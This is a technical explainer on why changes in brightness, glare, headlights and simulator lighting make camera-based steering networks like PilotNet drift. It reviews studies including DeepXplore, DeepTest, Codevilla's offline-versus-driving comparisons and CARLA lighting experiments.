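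Darkening the image can also switch a unit on. A mirror-image filter with weights −1 and +1 and a bias of +0.6 gives −0.34 at normal brightness, which the ReLU turns into 0. At half brightness it gives +0.13, so the next layer receives a signal that was absent at normal brightness.

A uniform change in brightness can even make the steering pull to one side. Suppose the left lane line is freshly painted, with a pixel value of 200, and the right one is worn, with a value of 170. At normal brightness, the edge filter's activations are 0.34 on the left and 0.11 on the right. At a gain of 0.8, they fall to 0.15 and 0. If later layers estimate the car's position by comparing the two lines, they no longer get a signal from the right one, even though the whole image darkened equally.

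A real first layer has 24 filters with 75 weights each, and their different thresholds make the change more gradual than in a two-weight example. The effect also depends on the non-linear function. ArvindChandran's copy of PilotNet uses the exponential linear unit, which would turn the −0.13 at half brightness into −0.12 instead of 0, so some of the edge signal would remain.

### Why the steering does not just get weaker

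In a ReLU network without biases, the output scales with the brightness of the image. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* that multiplying such a network's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. This is because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so every ReLU stays on or off as it was. With biases, scaling the input can push a sum across zero, as in the lane-paint example. The network then combines a different set of features, and its output can move in either direction.

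Herbreteau, Moebel and Kervrann (2023), in *Normalization-Equivariant Neural Networks with Application to Image Denoising*, define the relevant properties for a function $f$:

- scale-equivariant: $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$ for every $\lambda > 0$
- shift-equivariant: $f(x + \mu) = f(x) + \mu$ for every $\mu$
- normalisation-equivariant: both of these, so $f(\lambda x + \mu) = \lambda f(x) + \mu$

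They showed that DnCNN, a widely used network for removing image noise, has none of these properties. In one demonstration, they squeezed the same noisy image into two narrow brightness ranges, 0.08 to 0.12 and 0.48 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two versions had the same contrast and differed only by a constant, and both were within the range on which DnCNN had been trained. The network's output matched the clean image less closely for the darker version (31.5 decibels) than for the brighter one (35.2 decibels), so adding a constant was enough to change what the network did.

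Steering should be invariant to brightness, $f(\lambda x + \mu) = f(x)$, because the road bends just as sharply at dusk. Equivariance suits a denoiser, which should turn a brighter noisy picture into a brighter clean one. A bias-free PilotNet that divided pixel values by 255 would halve its output at half brightness. It would still go straight on a straight road, but in a bend with a radius of 50 metres it would output 0.01 per metre instead of 0.02, the correct value for a radius of 100 metres. A shift-equivariant version would be worse, because adding 0.1 to every normalised pixel would add 0.1 per metre to the steering command, enough on a straight road to send the car round a circle with a radius of 10 metres.

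### Shadows, glare and headlights

So far every pixel has changed by the same rule, but light on a real road rarely works that way. A tree's shadow darkens one part of the lane and leaves the rest in sun, which creates an edge at the shadow's border. Suppose the shadow multiplies pixel values by 0.4. On pale concrete with a value of 200, the border puts 200 next to 80, the same values as lane paint and asphalt in the example above. The first-layer edge filter therefore gives 0.34 for both, although later layers may still distinguish them by shape or direction.

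Glare can remove edges. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) imitates it by adding a round bright spot to the image and then clipping:

$$x' = \text{clip}\!\left(x + 255\,\alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2R^2}\right),\ 0,\ 255\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the centre of the spot, $R$ sets the spot's size (150 to 300 pixels) and $\alpha$ sets its strength (1.0 to 1.5). With $\alpha = 1$ and $R = 200$, asphalt with a value of 80 turns pure white up to 174 pixels from the centre. Anything brighter also turns white within that circle, so the lane line has no edge there.

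Clipping differs from the other operations because no later step can undo it. A network could in principle learn to compensate for a gain of 0.5, since the paint is still 2.5 times as bright as the asphalt. A gain of 2 sets every pixel that started at 128 or above to 255, so paint on pale concrete becomes indistinguishable from the road. Strong darkening also loses detail, through rounding. A gain of 0.1 leaves only 26 or 27 distinct levels, so asphalt at 80 and a patch of gravel at 84 both end up at 8.

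Headlights combine these effects. They light up a patch of road, leave its surroundings black and appear as saturated spots on oncoming cars. Recordings from real roads show that day and night images differ by more than a uniform darkening. Sevinc, Wu and Cruz (2025), in *Towards Closing the Domain Gap with Event Cameras*, reported an average grey value of 159.6 by day and 13.9 by night for the same type of camera. Multiplying the daytime pixel values by 0.087 would produce that drop, but it would also shrink their standard deviation, which measures spread, from 83.8 to about 7. The measured standard deviation at night was 40.5, which fits images that are mostly black with some very bright areas.

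Local changes may also be harder for a network to handle than uniform ones. Perez and Yu tested an image classifier that correctly classified 73.3% of ordinary photographs. Random uniform changes of gain and shift lowered its accuracy to 68.6%, while changes concentrated in one blob lowered it to 36.8%. The two kinds of change were not matched in strength, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

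### Training in one kind of light

A network could still work in the dark if it learned lower thresholds, or many filters that together cover a wide range of brightness. Behaviour cloning encourages it to learn these only if the training images include that range.

Consider an idealised case in which the asphalt has a value of exactly 80, or $z = -0.373$, in every training image. Take a network $F$ that steers well on these images and add one term:

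$$F'(o) = F(o) + 0.032\,(z_{\text{asphalt}} + 0.373)$$

The extra term is zero on every training image, so $F$ and $F'$ have the same training error. At half brightness, $z_{\text{asphalt}}$ is −0.686 and $F'$ steers 0.010 per metre further left than $F$. At one and a half times the brightness, it steers 0.010 per metre further right. With a coefficient of −0.032, the directions would swap. Variation in real asphalt limits how large such a term can be, but only weakly if the recordings come from similar afternoons. Two copies of PilotNet trained on the same recordings could therefore drift to opposite sides when the light changes.

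Sevinc's team measured the effect of missing light conditions by training a ResNet-50, a much larger network than PilotNet, to predict the steering angle from greyscale images. They report explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a network that gives the same answer for every image.

| Training images | Tested by day | Tested by night |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 0.402 | −0.030 |
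| Night only | −0.026 | 0.612 |
| Mostly day, some night | 0.388 | 0.263 |

The network trained only by day and the one trained only at night were equally useless in each other's conditions. The night-trained network did better at night than the day-trained one did by day, so darkness itself was not the obstacle. Including a minority of night images in the training data recovered part of the loss. However, the team trained on the first 85% of each recording and tested on the rest, so a network tested in familiar light was also tested on later parts of familiar trips, and some of the gap may come from the roads rather than the light.

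A nearly constant output would produce scores near zero, and there is some reason to expect such an output. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks on eight datasets and found that as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards a fixed value, close to the best single guess a network could make without any input. In the networks they examined more closely, unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the biases determined more of the output.

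For a steering network trained on squared error, the best single guess is the average training command. That is close to straight ahead if left and right turns balance, and slightly to the left if the recordings come from a circuit with mostly left bends. A network that drifted towards this value would turn too little in bends. This matches the Passat tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, in which darkening ended a run only at level 5, when the car understeered. The match is suggestive at best, because Kang's team did not test steering and found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

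### From a small error to the edge of the lane

Suppose a change of light adds a constant error $e$ to the steering command on a straight road, and nothing corrects it. The car then drives along a circle with a radius of $1/e$. After a short distance $s$, its sideways drift is approximately

$$y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e\,s^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e\,(vt)^2,$$

where $v$ is the speed and $t$ the time. An error of 0.01 per metre corresponds to a circle with a radius of 100 metres, which most passengers would barely notice as a turn. At 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres a second, the car covers 11.1 metres in two seconds and drifts

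$$y \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 11.1^2 \approx 0.6\ \text{m}.$$

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane has 0.6 metres on each side, so it reaches the lane line after about two seconds. The drift grows with the square of the time, so it would be about 2.5 metres after four seconds. The car travels the same 11 metres forward before reaching the line at any speed, but at 100 km/h it does so in 0.4 seconds.

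### How recovery can hold the car off centre

The calculation leaves out the network's response to its own drift. PilotNet learned from shifted and rotated images to steer back to the centre, so as the car moves right, a correction to the left should grow. A simple model of the command on a straight road is

$$\frac{1}{r} = e - Ky - H\psi.$$

Here $y$ is the distance to the right of the centre, $\psi$ is the angle by which the car points to the right of the road, and $K$ and $H$ are the strengths of the learned corrections for position and angle. The car settles when it points along the road and the command is zero, which happens at

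$$y = \frac{e}{K}.$$

The error now makes the car drive parallel to the centre line at a fixed distance from it, instead of leaving the lane. Without the $H\psi$ term, the car in this model swings from side to side indefinitely. That may be why NVIDIA's early robot wandered off its path until the team added rotated images.

NVIDIA did not publish a value for $K$, but in the earlier training-label example, the two-second return to the centre starts with a command of $y/v^2$, which gives $K = 1/v^2$, or about 0.032 at 20 km/h. An error of 0.01 per metre caused a lane departure without correction, but with this value of $K$ it produces an offset of about 0.3 metres.

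This protection has limits. In the 3-metre lane, an error above about 0.019 per metre makes the car settle beyond the line. On a narrow street, an offset of 0.3 metres may be enough to clip a parked car. Images from far off centre were also rare in NVIDIA's training data, so the network had little training for a car that has drifted by more than a metre.

The greatest danger is that the light can cause a steering error and weaken the correction at the same time, because the network has to detect the lane's edges before it can estimate how far off centre the car is. If dim light halves $K$, the offset doubles to 0.6 metres and the car is on the line. If the edge signals vanish, as in the half-brightness example, $K$ falls to zero and the network no longer corrects the drift. A bend makes this worse. If the network outputs zero in a curve with a radius of 50 metres, the error is 0.02 per metre,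 and the car drifts the 0.6 metres to the line in about 1.4 seconds.

An offset that keeps the car inside the lane is easy to miss in a closed-loop test because it neither lowers the success rate nor raises the steering jitter. Lambertenghi's team interpreted a high cross-track error with low jitter as a sign of a smooth but biased path, although their example was a blurred image, not a dark one.

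## What do tests on recorded images show, and do they predict crashes?

A change in lighting may keep a car 30 centimetres off centre without lowering its success rate. A test on recorded images can still detect the steering error that causes the offset, but it is hard to tell whether an error of a given size would have put the car off the road.

### Judging an output without a correct answer

A photograph of a road has no single correct steering command, because drivers can take the same bend slightly tighter or wider. Testers therefore need something else to compare the network's output against.

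Tests on recorded images usually treat the human driver's command at that moment as the correct steering. Using that command for a darkened image assumes that the driver would have steered the same way in dimmer light. This is reasonable for changes in brightness, but it would be wrong for an image rotated by 30 degrees.

A tester without human steering commands can compare the network's output on the edited image with its output on the original. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It checks how two outputs relate, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct one. Here, the steering should barely change when only the lighting does.

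Testers can also compare the outputs of several networks, which is called differential testing. If two networks steer left and a third steers right on the same image, at least one of them is wrong. The method misses any mistake that all the networks make, and networks trained on the same recordings probably share quite a few.

### The same average error, three different drives

Most studies condense the differences into a mean squared error, the quantity that training also minimises. The maximum deviation is the largest single difference:

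$$\text{maximum deviation} = \max_i \left|F_\theta(o_i) - a_i\right|$$

This example uses three invented networks on a straight road at 20 km/h, with 100 images recorded at ten per second. Errors are in the same unit as PilotNet's output, 1/r.

| Network | Error on the 100 images | Mean squared error | Maximum deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
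| B | 0 on 99 images, +0.1 on one | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| C | +0.01 on every image | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

All three networks have the same mean squared error. Network A's errors cancel out, so the car barely weaves. Network C has a steady bias, which carries the car 0.6 metres sideways in two seconds if nothing corrects it.

Network B is harder to judge. An error of 0.1 that lasts a tenth of a second moves the car less than 2 centimetres sideways and leaves it pointing about 3 degrees off the road's direction, which the network can correct on the following images. But if the tester had kept only one image per second, the bad image might represent a full second of driving. The same error would then move the car about 1.5 metres sideways and out of its lane, even though the average would be just as low.

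The maximum deviation distinguishes B from the harmless A but is the same for A and C. An average that keeps the plus and minus signs is 0.01 for C but only 0.001 for B and zero for A. Neither measure replaces looking at the errors in the order they occurred.

### DeepXplore and the darker photograph

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows two nearly identical photographs of a road with a guardrail, one slightly darker than the other. A DAVE-2 network correctly steered left on the lighter image but steered right on the darker one. The caption describes the car crashing into the guardrail, but the team ran the network only on still images.

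They found the pair with a search program, also called DeepXplore, which they ran on three DAVE-2 variants:

- DAVE-orig followed NVIDIA's layers, though apparently with batch normalisation at the input instead of fixed constants.
- DAVE-norminit left out that batch normalisation and started training from differently scaled weights.
- DAVE-dropout had fewer layers and used dropout.

All three learned from the same 101,396 images from a public steering competition run by Udacity.

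The program starts from an image on which the networks agree and picks one network at random. It calculates whether brightening or darkening the image would push that network's output away from the others, then changes every pixel by the same amount in that direction, and repeats this until the networks disagree. It also tries to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test image activates. This measure is similar to code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests have run.

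The program started from 2,000 images for each variant and produced 1,720 disagreements for DAVE-orig, 1,866 for DAVE-norminit and 1,930 for DAVE-dropout. These disagreements were hard to predict from ordinary test accuracy, which Pei's team reported as 1 minus the mean squared error. All three variants scored between 99.91% and 99.96%, and DAVE-dropout, which scored highest, also had the most disagreements.

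These counts do not include the size of the brightness change, so readers cannot tell from them how often a modest change was enough. The team defined disagreement for networks that choose among classes, but gave no threshold for how far apart two steering angles had to be to count as disagreement. The team also searched for the worst brightness for each image, and the light on a real road is not selected that way.

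The reversed steering is still informative because the edit was simple. Adding the same constant to every pixel doesn't change the output of a filter whose weights sum to zero, unless pixels clip. The reversal therefore probably came from filters that also respond to overall brightness.

### DeepTest and the definition of an error

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) tested three entries from the same Udacity competition, using a tool that can test one network at a time, whereas DeepXplore needs several. Epoch, which finished sixth, was a single convolutional network. Chauffeur, which finished third, added a second network with a memory of the previous 100 images. Rambo, which finished second, combined three convolutional networks, two of them inspired by NVIDIA's design, and used the differences between three consecutive images as input.

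DeepTest changed brightness by adding between 10 and 100 to every pixel value, in steps of 10. For what it called contrast, it multiplied every value by 1.2 to 3.0, which also brightens the image. Multiplying by 3 turns every pixel that started at 85 or above pure white. Neither edit darkened the images, so DeepTest contains no evidence about dusk or tunnels.

An output counted as an error if it was much further from the human command than the network's usual mistakes:

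$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{t,i})^2 > \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human steering angle, $\theta_{t,i}$ is the network's output on the edited image, and $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is its mean squared error on the unedited ones. For the main results $\lambda$ was 5. That gave 6,339 errors across all the edits, including these:

| Edit | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
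|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 |
| Contrast (gain) | 31 | 12 | 0 |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 |
| Artificial rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Artificial fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |

Brightness accounts for 144 errors, about 2% of the total, while one network in artificial fog accounts for almost two thirds of the total. Rambo's brightness count may be low because its input uses the differences between three consecutive images, which don't change when the same constant is added to all three.

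Oddly, the rule tolerates larger deviations from less accurate networks. Tian's team scaled the outputs so that 1 stood for 25 degrees. If their published mean squared errors are in the same units, Rambo's output counted as an error only when it was at least about 12.5 degrees from the human command, while the threshold for Epoch, the least accurate of the three, was nearly 18 degrees.

The totals also depend heavily on the choice of threshold, $\lambda$. For the simple edits, which include brightness, contrast and blur but not rain or fog, the tool reported 23,391 errors at $\lambda = 1$, 330 at $\lambda = 5$ and 3 at $\lambda = 10$.

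Another filter probably made the brightness count too low. To exclude edits such as large rotations, after which the human steering command no longer applies, the team left out any simple edit, at any strength, that changed a network's mean squared error over the whole image set by more than 0.03. But the human command still applies after an image is brightened, so the filter would also have removed brightness levels that made a network much worse over the whole set.

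Tian and colleagues checked the 6,339 reported errors by eye and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. They acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. An output that looks dangerous on a still image might cause a crash, but the team did not test this by letting any of the networks drive.

Neuron coverage, the idea that linked the two projects, has held up much worse than the simpler idea of altering an image and checking whether the steering changes. In DeepTest's own data, the rank correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for Epoch but about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo, and *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites later doubts about whether higher coverage is a meaningful goal for testing.

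### A common scale for brightness, blur and noise

DeepTest's counts cannot show whether a network is more sensitive to brightness than to blur, because there is no reason to think that adding 50 to every pixel is as strong a change as blurring over 5 by 5 pixels. *Improving Robustness of Learning-based Autonomous Steering* (2021) describes a way to put different corruptions on one scale. It appears to be an early version of *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (2021), in which Shen, Zheng and colleagues presented a method for training steering networks to cope with corrupted images.

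The scale is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ, such as originals and darkened copies. A program feeds both sets through a network trained to recognise objects, then compares the averages and spread of the features it extracts from each set. Two identical sets have a distance of zero, and stronger corruption generally increases it. A tester can choose a level of darkening and a level of blur with the same FID and compare the steering errors they cause.

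Setting the levels by FID is fairer than setting them by eye, but equal FID doesn't guarantee equal difficulty for steering. FID depends on features that help to tell objects apart, and a change that matters little for recognising a dog could still wipe out a faint lane line.

Shen's team reported improvements of up to 87% on images with several perturbations and up to 77% on images with perturbations new to the network. These percentages measure the gain from the training method. They don't show how many degrees the steering changes when an image gets 20% darker, or how often a change of that size leads to a crash.

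### Does a low error on recordings mean good driving?

Codevilla and colleagues measured how error on recorded images relates to driving performance. They trained 45 networks in the CARLA simulator, varying depth, training method, cameras and the amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. They evaluated each network at several stages of training, both on recordings and in driving tests of 25 trips. For the main analysis, the networks drove through a town in soft rain at sunset. Neither the town nor these conditions appeared in the training data.

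The team then dropped the half with the worst recorded-image scores and calculated the correlation between recorded-image error and success rate in the rest. A correlation of 1 (ignoring the sign) would mean that the error predicts the success rate perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

| Error measure | Recorded images | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
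| Mean squared error | front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | front camera, with disturbed driving | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | three cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of images with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | front camera | 0.65 |
| Share of images with an error above a set fraction of the correct command | front camera | 0.64 |

The usual test, mean squared error on images from a front camera, was the worst predictor of success rate. Its correlation with success rate was 0.39, so it accounts for about 15% of the variation. In the new town, two networks had the same mean squared error of 0.0066, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14.

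The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.39. Dropping the worst half narrows the range of errors, which tends to weaken a correlation, and a success rate based on 25 trips can easily be off by 10 percentage points through luck. But the same limits applied to the other measures, which still did better, so they don't explain the standard test's weaker result.

The improvement from three cameras fits the model of recovery in the previous section. The side cameras were turned 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees when it points the wrong way. In "disturbed driving", the software briefly jogged the steering so that the recordings would include recoveries. A test on centred images alone can measure the constant error $e$ that a change of light adds, but it shows almost nothing about the corrections $K$ and $H$ that would bring the car back, which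 may matter more.

Codevilla's team also tried adding up errors over several consecutive images and weighting them by speed, which should have caught slow drifts, but neither change raised the correlation. This is probably because the images still came from the expert's path, so the calculation added up the network's errors without including the views the car would have had after making them.

The study compared different networks in the same light, which limits how far its results apply to lighting tests. Someone who darkens images wants to know whether the same network will crash more in different light. A measure that ranks networks badly might still be useful for predicting that, or it might be even worse.

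### A failed test on recordings means more than a passed one

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Fitash Ul Haq and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg compared the two kinds of test, one scenario at a time. They connected steering networks from the Udacity competition to PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Each scenario specified the road shape, the weather and the other traffic. For each one, they calculated the network's average error on a recorded sequence and also let it drive in the simulator, counting a safety violation when the car strayed 1.5 metres or more from the centre of its lane.

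The team first found that errors on simulated images were similar to errors on real ones, so it used simulated recordings for the comparison.

Every large error on a recording went with a severe violation when the network drove, but many other violations occurred without any large error on the recording, because small errors had built up over time. The same group's *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) again found that tests on recordings missed many of the violations that driving revealed.

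Haq's team found that large errors always led to violations, but they averaged the error over a whole sequence. Such an average is large only if the network is wrong by a lot or for a long time. DeepTest flags single images, so a large error like network B's might do no harm if the network recovers on the next image, if the road is wide, or if the error comes and goes with a passing shadow. In a tight bend, the same error can be enough to cause a crash, as with the network in Codevilla's study that crashed on every trip.

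An average can hide poor steering in turns on real roads too. Codevilla and colleagues examined networks that chose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right on 1,816 dashcam videos. The simplest network chose correctly 78% of the time overall, but only 32% of the time in turns. A more complex one scored only slightly higher overall, at 82%, but reached 49% in turns. Reporting the error in turns separately is easy, and a study of brightness should do so at each brightness level.

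*Mind the Gap!* (2021) is more critical. It calls tests of the network alone model-level testing and tests of the whole car system-level testing, and compares model-level testing to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program in isolation. It calls model-level testing of driving networks ineffective in production because nobody can trace how small prediction errors lead to a failure. That goes a little too far. By Haq's results, a network that does badly on darkened recordings is very likely to drive badly in the same conditions, so model-level testing can rule networks out, though it can't show that they are safe.

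There is less evidence from physical cars, although the Passat tests of 2026 also compared errors on recorded images with failures on the road. In *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen (2023) trained several PilotNet-based networks on 460 kilometres of recordings from Estonian rally roads. They used errors on another 80 kilometres of recordings to help choose which networks to test in a car, but warned that these errors have only "modest correlations with driving ability".

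Their road results also varied between sessions with the same network. One network, driving the same 4.3-kilometre track in both directions, needed one intervention in one session, seven in another and one in a third. These figures exclude its worst session, which the team discarded for each network to allow for unusual weather, such as excessive sun, and differences between safety drivers. The network's error on the stored recordings was the same for all three sessions, so it could not have predicted the difference between them.

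## What goes wrong in CARLA when the light changes?

After the Estonian road tests, nobody could recreate a particular day's sunlight to check whether it had caused the extra interventions. In CARLA, a tester can start every drive from the same spot under the same sun, then lower the sun without changing the rest of the street. But the simulator changes other things when the sun goes down, including the simulated camera's settings.

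### Sun, clouds and weather presets

The CARLA source code describes the weather with 14 numbers. The most important for lighting are sun altitude (the sun's height above the horizon, 75 degrees by default), sun azimuth (its compass direction, 0 degrees by default) and cloudiness. Cloudiness starts at 0, and CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h* allows values up to 100.

The direct sunlight on each square metre of flat road is proportional to the sine of the sun's altitude, so at 15 degrees the road gets about 27% of what it gets at 75 degrees, even before the air absorbs any. As the sun drops between those altitudes, the shadow of a 5-metre pole grows from 1.3 metres to nearly 19. The sun's azimuth determines whether that shadow lies along the lane or across it, and whether the sun shines into the camera. If a study gives the sun's altitude but not its direction relative to the road, readers can't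 tell either of these things.

Many testers choose a preset instead of setting each number. Docs.rs' *carla 0.14.1*, the documentation of a third-party program for controlling CARLA, describes presets such as "clear noon". Each preset sets the clouds, rain, puddles, wind, sun, fog and wetness, so switching from a dry preset to a rainy one can also change the light.

Even if a tester changes only the sun's altitude, other lights in the scene can change too. According to CARLA's *1st. World and client*, night mode starts and the street lights turn on when the altitude drops below 0 degrees. CARLA's *VehicleLightStage.cpp*, part of the program that drives the simulated traffic, turns on the other cars' lights earlier, when the sun drops below 15 degrees. If a network drives well at 16 degrees and badly at 14, the cause may be the other cars' headlights.

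CARLA's weather changes only what the cameras record, not the physics. A simulated car doesn't skid on a wet road, so when a camera-only network crashes in rain and drives safely without it, the cause must be in the images.

### How automatic exposure hides or exaggerates a change

CARLA's camera imitates the way a real camera lets in more light when a scene gets darker. CARLA's *Cameras and sensors* describes this effect as a change in the image's gamma that simulates how the eye adapts to dark or bright surroundings. A July 2019 edition lists the camera's post-processing effects as on by default and the gamma as 2.2.

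A simplified camera model, which ignores CARLA's other image adjustments, shows why this matters. Let $L$ be the light that reaches the camera from a surface and $E$ the exposure, scaled so that $EL = 1$ gives pure white. The pixel value is then

$$x = 255\,(EL)^{1/2.2}.$$

Take the lane paint at 200 and the asphalt at 80 from the earlier examples:

| Situation | Lane paint | Asphalt |
|---|---|---|
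| Original scene | 200 | 80 |
| Half the light, exposure fixed | 146 | 58 |
| Half the light, exposure doubles | 200 | 80 |
| Same light on the road, exposure falls to a quarter | 107 | 43 |

With a fixed exposure, halving the light multiplies the pixel values by 0.73. The light would have to fall to about 22% of its original level to halve them. If the exposure doubles to compensate, the network receives the same image as before, so the test doesn't measure how the network responds to a darker image.

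The last row shows the opposite problem. When the sun or a bright lamp enters the picture, automatic exposure can darken the whole image even though the road is as well lit as before. A comment in CARLA's street lamp code describes a case where lamps that glowed far too brightly lowered the exposure.

A newly created camera in CARLA starts at a default exposure. Without correction, it takes seconds to adapt, and the sky flashes white. A car at 20 km/h would travel about 17 metres during three seconds of these badly exposed images. The current camera code, *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp*, makes the exposure jump to its target, so it settles from the second image on.

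Motion blur also changes with the light. By default, CARLA's current code calculates how long a real camera would keep its shutter open, from 0.05 milliseconds in bright light to 20 in the dark, and blurs the image to match. At 20 km/h, the car moves 11 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. A night test with these settings therefore also tests how the network handles blur, unless the tester turns off the link between light and blur.

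Two studies of "sunset" can therefore differ in the sun's height and direction, the clouds, the exposure and the blur. The code can log the exposure of every image, and publishing that log with the sun's position would make such studies much easier to compare.

### The CARLA version matters too

CARLA's rendering has changed several times. Version 0.9.8, released in March 2020, added night mode and more detailed control of the weather (CARLA, 2020). Earlier experiments, including those by Codevilla's team in 2018 and Michelmore's team in 2019, could not use night mode. A later release changed the rendering by moving to version 4.26 of Unreal Engine, the game engine that draws the images (CARLA, 2021).

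In December 2024, CARLA 0.10.0 switched to Unreal Engine 5.5, which includes Lumen, a lighting system that models how light bounces between surfaces and could make sunsets more realistic. But the release notes, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024), list the weather as fixed to daylight. Users couldn't move the sun or add clouds, so anyone who wanted to test a network at dusk had to stay with the older engine.

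*CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025), part of the simulator's older 0.9 line, announced a connection to Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that can change the weather and lighting of CARLA's output from a text prompt. This adds variety, but a prompt is a poor way to define a lighting test because the word "sunset" doesn't specify the sun's angle or the exposure.

The current CARLA documentation describes version 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8 and lets users control the weather again. The engine change also affected the street lamps. Lamps from the Unreal Engine 4 era had a brightness setting of about 20. According to comments in the CARLA lamp code, the new engine treats this as 20 lumens, which is so dim that night scenes came out black. An earlier correction gave each lamp about a million lumens, while a real LED street lamp produces 10,000 to 25,000. The code now converts the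 old settings to that realistic range. Depending on the version of the code, a network could have been tested on a black street or a floodlit one in the same town with the same sun angle.

### A PilotNet that had seen only clear noon

The modified PilotNet that Michelmore and colleagues trained only at "clear noon" in 2019 also had to drive in other weather, including rain.

In the small driving task, the car started about 10 metres from a roundabout and had to take the first exit. CARLA's built-in autopilot, which steers without the camera network, supplied the training drives. The researchers drew boundaries on either side of the correct path and counted a drive as safe if the car stayed between them. Their main measure was the probability of a safe drive.

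They compared three versions of the network. All three were Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed value for each. Drawing a set of weights from that distribution gives one ordinary network, and drawing again gives a slightly different one. An exact distribution is too hard to calculate, so each version approximated it in its own way:

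- Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout switched on after training, so each pass through the network uses a different random selection of units.
- Variational inference assumes that the distribution is a bell curve for each weight and adjusts the curves to fit.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo collects many sets of weights by a guided random search, without assuming a shape.

| Version | Weather included | Probability of a safe drive |
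|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | all | 0.766 |
| Variational inference | all | 0.91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | all except rain | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | all | 0.58 |

The dropout network was the only one with a perfect score at clear noon, so a tester who looked only at the training weather would have picked it. It had the lowest score once rain was included.

The dropout network did slightly better than the Hamiltonian one in dim afternoon light, but Michelmore and colleagues gave no separate figure for the afternoon, so we can only estimate the effect of light roughly from the overall figures. If half of the dry drives took place at clear noon, where the network never failed, the rest must have been safe about 74% of the time to give an average of 87%. If fewer took place at noon, the rest were safe more often than that. The changes in light and cloud therefore did some harm,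 but most drives remained safe.

Rain did far more damage. If rainy drives made up a third of the total, nearly all of them must have failed for the average to drop from 0.87 to 0.58. If they made up half, about 29% of them were safe. Either way, the result fits the team's description of a catastrophic failure in rain. The average also depends heavily on the mix of weather, so adding more rainy drives would have lowered it without any change to the network.

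The scores of the other two versions partly reflect problems that had little to do with weather. The variational network drove consistently in all conditions, and its main fault was veering into the roundabout's centre lane. The Hamiltonian network's weights were spread so widely that more of its drives strayed outside the boundary.

The three versions also appear to have used the same convolutional layers, taken from the dropout network, and to have differed only in the later layers. If so, they all extracted the same features from a rainy image, yet one performed badly in rain and another was barely affected. The convolutions must then have preserved enough information about the road for at least one version to steer. This is some evidence that the loss of lane edges in the early layers doesn't explain every failure, although it concerns rain, not darkness.

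These results apply only loosely to the original PilotNet. The small grey images had about a thirteenth as many values as NVIDIA's colour input. The network had also learned only a few short manoeuvres in one kind of weather, so a failure in rain is not very surprising. The researchers thought that training in all weathers would probably restore a perfect score, but they did not test this.

### Separating light from rain, towns and traffic

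Codevilla's main driving test also changed several things at once, so a crash could be due to the new street layout, the wet road or the low sun. It was still a reasonable way to find out which networks cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

CARLA's separate settings make a cleaner experiment possible. A tester could begin with a set of drives at clear noon in the training town, without other traffic, and then run four more sets:

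1. Lower the sun and leave everything else as it was.
2. Put the sun back and add clouds.
3. Remove the clouds and add rain and a wet road.
4. Return to clear noon and move to a new town.

Comparing each set with the first shows the effect of one change. The rain set would look odd, with water falling from a clear sky, but the low-sun set would show the effect of light alone. Traffic needs its own comparison because other cars can cause collisions in any weather and also add light at night.

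Testing one change at a time can still miss failures caused by a combination of changes. A network might steer correctly with a low sun on a dry road and with a wet road at noon, but fail when a low sun reflects off a wet road. To find such a failure, the tester has to run the combination as well and compare it with both single changes.

### How many drives make a reliable estimate?

If a car finishes 9 of 10 drives, its true success rate could easily be 75%. Michelmore and colleagues calculated how many drives are enough with the following bound:

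$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of drives, $\theta$ is the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability, and $\gamma$ is the accepted chance that the error is larger than that. The team called it a Chernoff bound, and it is the same formula as the Hoeffding bound. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, both $\theta$ and $\gamma$ are 0.05:

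$$n > \frac{1}{2 \times 0.05^2}\,\ln(40) = 200 \times 3.689 = 737.8$$

The tester therefore needs 738 drives. This number is inversely proportional to the square of the allowed error, so an error of at most 0.01 would require 18,445 drives.

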